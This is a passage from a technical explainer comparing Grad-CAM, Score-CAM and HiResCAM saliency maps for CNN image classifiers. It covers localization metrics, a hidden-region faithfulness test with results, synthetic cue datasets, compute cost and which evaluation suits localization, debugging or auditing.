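Another common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the highlighted region and the true region divided by the total area they cover. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM had the best average IoU for birds and pets on ConvNeXt-Base, ahead of Grad-CAM and the paper's own method. The paper's method did best on insertion and deletion, which test whether a map finds the parts that drive the prediction rather than whether it covers the whole animal.

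In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) argue that IoU should never be used to measure whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a correct map will highlight the tracks and get a low IoU. They accept IoU for judging the network if the explanation method is already known to be faithful.

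This changes how to read the chest X-ray results of Khadka and colleagues. On 1,000 scans with boxes drawn by radiologists, Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.060 and Score-CAM 0.055. The network was a DenseNet-121, which ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM divides the logit exactly among the cells of the last layer. The overlap may be poor partly because Grad-CAM correctly showed that the network relied on something outside the boxes. The coarse grid could also reduce the overlap, since a cell can be much larger than a lesion.

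### Averaging can highlight unused regions

Draelos and Carin object to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. For example, a channel might have activations $(4, 0, 3, 0)$ and a head that multiplies the first two cells by 1 and the last two by 0. The logit is 4, and cell 3 contributes nothing to it. The gradients are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 0.5 and produces the map $(2, 0, 1.5, 0)$, in which cell 3 is still three quarters as bright as cell 1.

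HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gets $(4, 0, 0, 0)$. For a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, with weights $w_{k,i}^c$ and a constant $b_c$, the logit is

$$S^c = b_c + \sum_i\sum_k w_{k,i}^c A_i^k$$

The gradient for channel $k$ at cell $i$ is $w_{k,i}^c$, so HiResCAM's score for the cell, before any ReLU, is exactly what the cell contributes to the logit. Score-CAM shares Grad-CAM's weakness because it also applies one weight to the whole channel. In the example, it would also make cell 3 three quarters as bright as cell 1.

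To measure the effect, Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, retrained them on photos of 20 kinds of object, and calculated how far each map was from the true contributions. Grad-CAM differed from the true contributions for every class, with an average distance between 0.63 and 3.03 depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because the true contributions are, by definition, the HiResCAM map.

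Although Grad-CAM's maps departed from the network's calculation, they had the higher IoU with the objects, at 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet and 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet. Paid workers who compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet usually judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger and more focused on the object.

The objection applies to Grad-CAM on networks whose heads treat positions differently, but not on a standard ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, HiResCAM also loses its guarantee.

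### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, turned this objection into a known-answer test that includes Score-CAM. They modified VGG-16 so that its last convolutional layer produces a 14 by 14 grid, then permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. As a result, the bottom 54 of the photo's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output. This region is smaller than the area covered by the nine grid rows because cells above them still respond to some pixels below.

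They trained this network on ImageNet. It reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blocked weights, so it was still a reasonable classifier. They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. One set joins slices of two ImageNet photos, and the other uses more natural-looking images from the generator DALL·E 3.

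The score is the size of the map in the hidden part relative to the size of the whole map:

$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{hidden}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}$$

A correct map scores 0, and a uniform map would score about 49, which is 100 times the square root of 0.24. The table gives the average and the spread over the images.

| Method | Joined photos | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
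| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted an animal that the network could not have used. Convolutional filters respond to an animal wherever it appears, so the activation maps cover both animals. A method that gives each channel a single weight can't separate them.

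Score-CAM scored about three points higher than Grad-CAM on both sets. The difference is small compared with the variation between images, but there is a plausible reason for it. If a channel is active only on the hidden animal, its mask leaves little visible to the network, so Score-CAM will tend to give the channel a low weight. Grad-CAM can give it a high weight because of gradients in the visible cells, where the channel isn't active.

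Taimeskhanov and colleagues also study Grad-CAM on an untrained network with one convolutional layer and a linear head that ignores the lower half of the image. They prove that with more than 20 filters, the expected score at a location is positive wherever the photo isn't black, even in the ignored half. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network, because with a random head the expected score before the ReLU is zero, and only the ReLU makes it positive.

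The test penalizes highlights in the wrong place but not missing ones, so HiResCAM gets a perfect score even though its map is incomplete. All the gradients in the bottom nine rows of the grid are zero, so after upsampling the map is blank over the bottom 61% of the photo. Only 24% of the photo could not have influenced the prediction, so HiResCAM leaves blank another 37% that could have.

The test also relies on an unusual network that doesn't use part of its last grid. A standard ResNet can't leave out cells in this way because its average pooling includes every cell, so the results for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can't be carried over to a ResNet-50. A limited search found no comparable result for Score-CAM.

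### A task with one useful cue

One can also design a task in which only one part of each image predicts the label, instead of restricting the network. Domeniconi and colleagues placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds they had not seen in training. A good map should therefore highlight the shape.

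They tested the metrics on this dataset by comparing each metric's scores with the similarity between the saliency maps and the true shapes, using ten saliency methods and four networks. Average drop had the weakest correlation with the ground truth, both on this dataset and on FunnyBirds, an existing synthetic dataset of cartoon birds with removable parts. ARCC, which replaces average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, had the strongest correlation on the shapes and about tied with ROAD on the birds.

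The true map isn't quite certain even here, because a network might tell a triangle from a circle by its corners and ignore the rest of the outline. The experiment also doesn't settle the choice between the two methods, because it includes Score-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM and applies CAM methods to an early layer instead of the usual last one.

Someone concerned about a particular cue can add it to the training images and test whether each method highlights it. For scanner labels, for example, one can add a small mark to the training images of one class, retrain the network, and confirm that removing the mark changes its predictions. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps of the marked images should then highlight the mark. Its position should vary between images, since otherwise a map that always highlights the same corner would succeed.

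### What the difference in cost means

For a target layer with 512 channels, such as the last convolutional layer in VGG-16, Score-CAM needs 513 forward passes, although batching them saves time. In Khadka and colleagues' tests, Score-CAM took about 110 times as long as Grad-CAM on the VGG networks and about 70 times as long on the networks with a linear head.

Score-CAM needs just over a million forward passes for 2,000 photos. Evaluating the maps by insertion and deletion in steps of 1% takes about 200 passes per map, or 400,000 in total, which is far more than Grad-CAM needs to produce its maps. Score-CAM is practical for explaining 50 disputed predictions, but it is probably too slow for a service that attaches a map to every prediction. The extra running time also adds up quickly for someone who reruns the maps after each training run.

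### Which test fits which purpose

If the goal is to find objects, for instance to draw rough boxes without paying for annotations, localization is the right test. The map needs to cover the whole object, even if the network used only part of it. A few hundred images with boxes from the user's own data are enough for a comparison, which should include the plain sum of activation maps because it takes less compute than either method.

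For debugging, choosing the method with the best localization score could mean choosing one that hides the bug, because a map that reveals reliance on snow or a scanner label will score badly. Testing whether each method highlights a planted cue is much closer to the actual problem. Once a map suggests a suspicious region, editing that region and seeing whether the prediction changes tests the suspicion directly, and a false lead wastes little time. Grad-CAM's speed helps because debugging involves many images and repeated training.

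Such errors matter more in an audit, because someone may rely on the claim that a network did or did not use part of an image. Given the results on the hidden animals, a highlight from Score-CAM, or from Grad-CAM on a VGG-style network, can't support the claim that the network used a region. Even HiResCAM leaves usable parts of the photo blank, so a dark region can't support the claim that the network ignored it. The auditor should change the region in several ways, using different fill colours or content from other photos, and report how the class scores respond. If the auditor can influence the network's design, average pooling followed by one linear layer makes Grad-CAM's division of the logit exact at the last layer. Score-CAM's masking scores can't guarantee an exact division.
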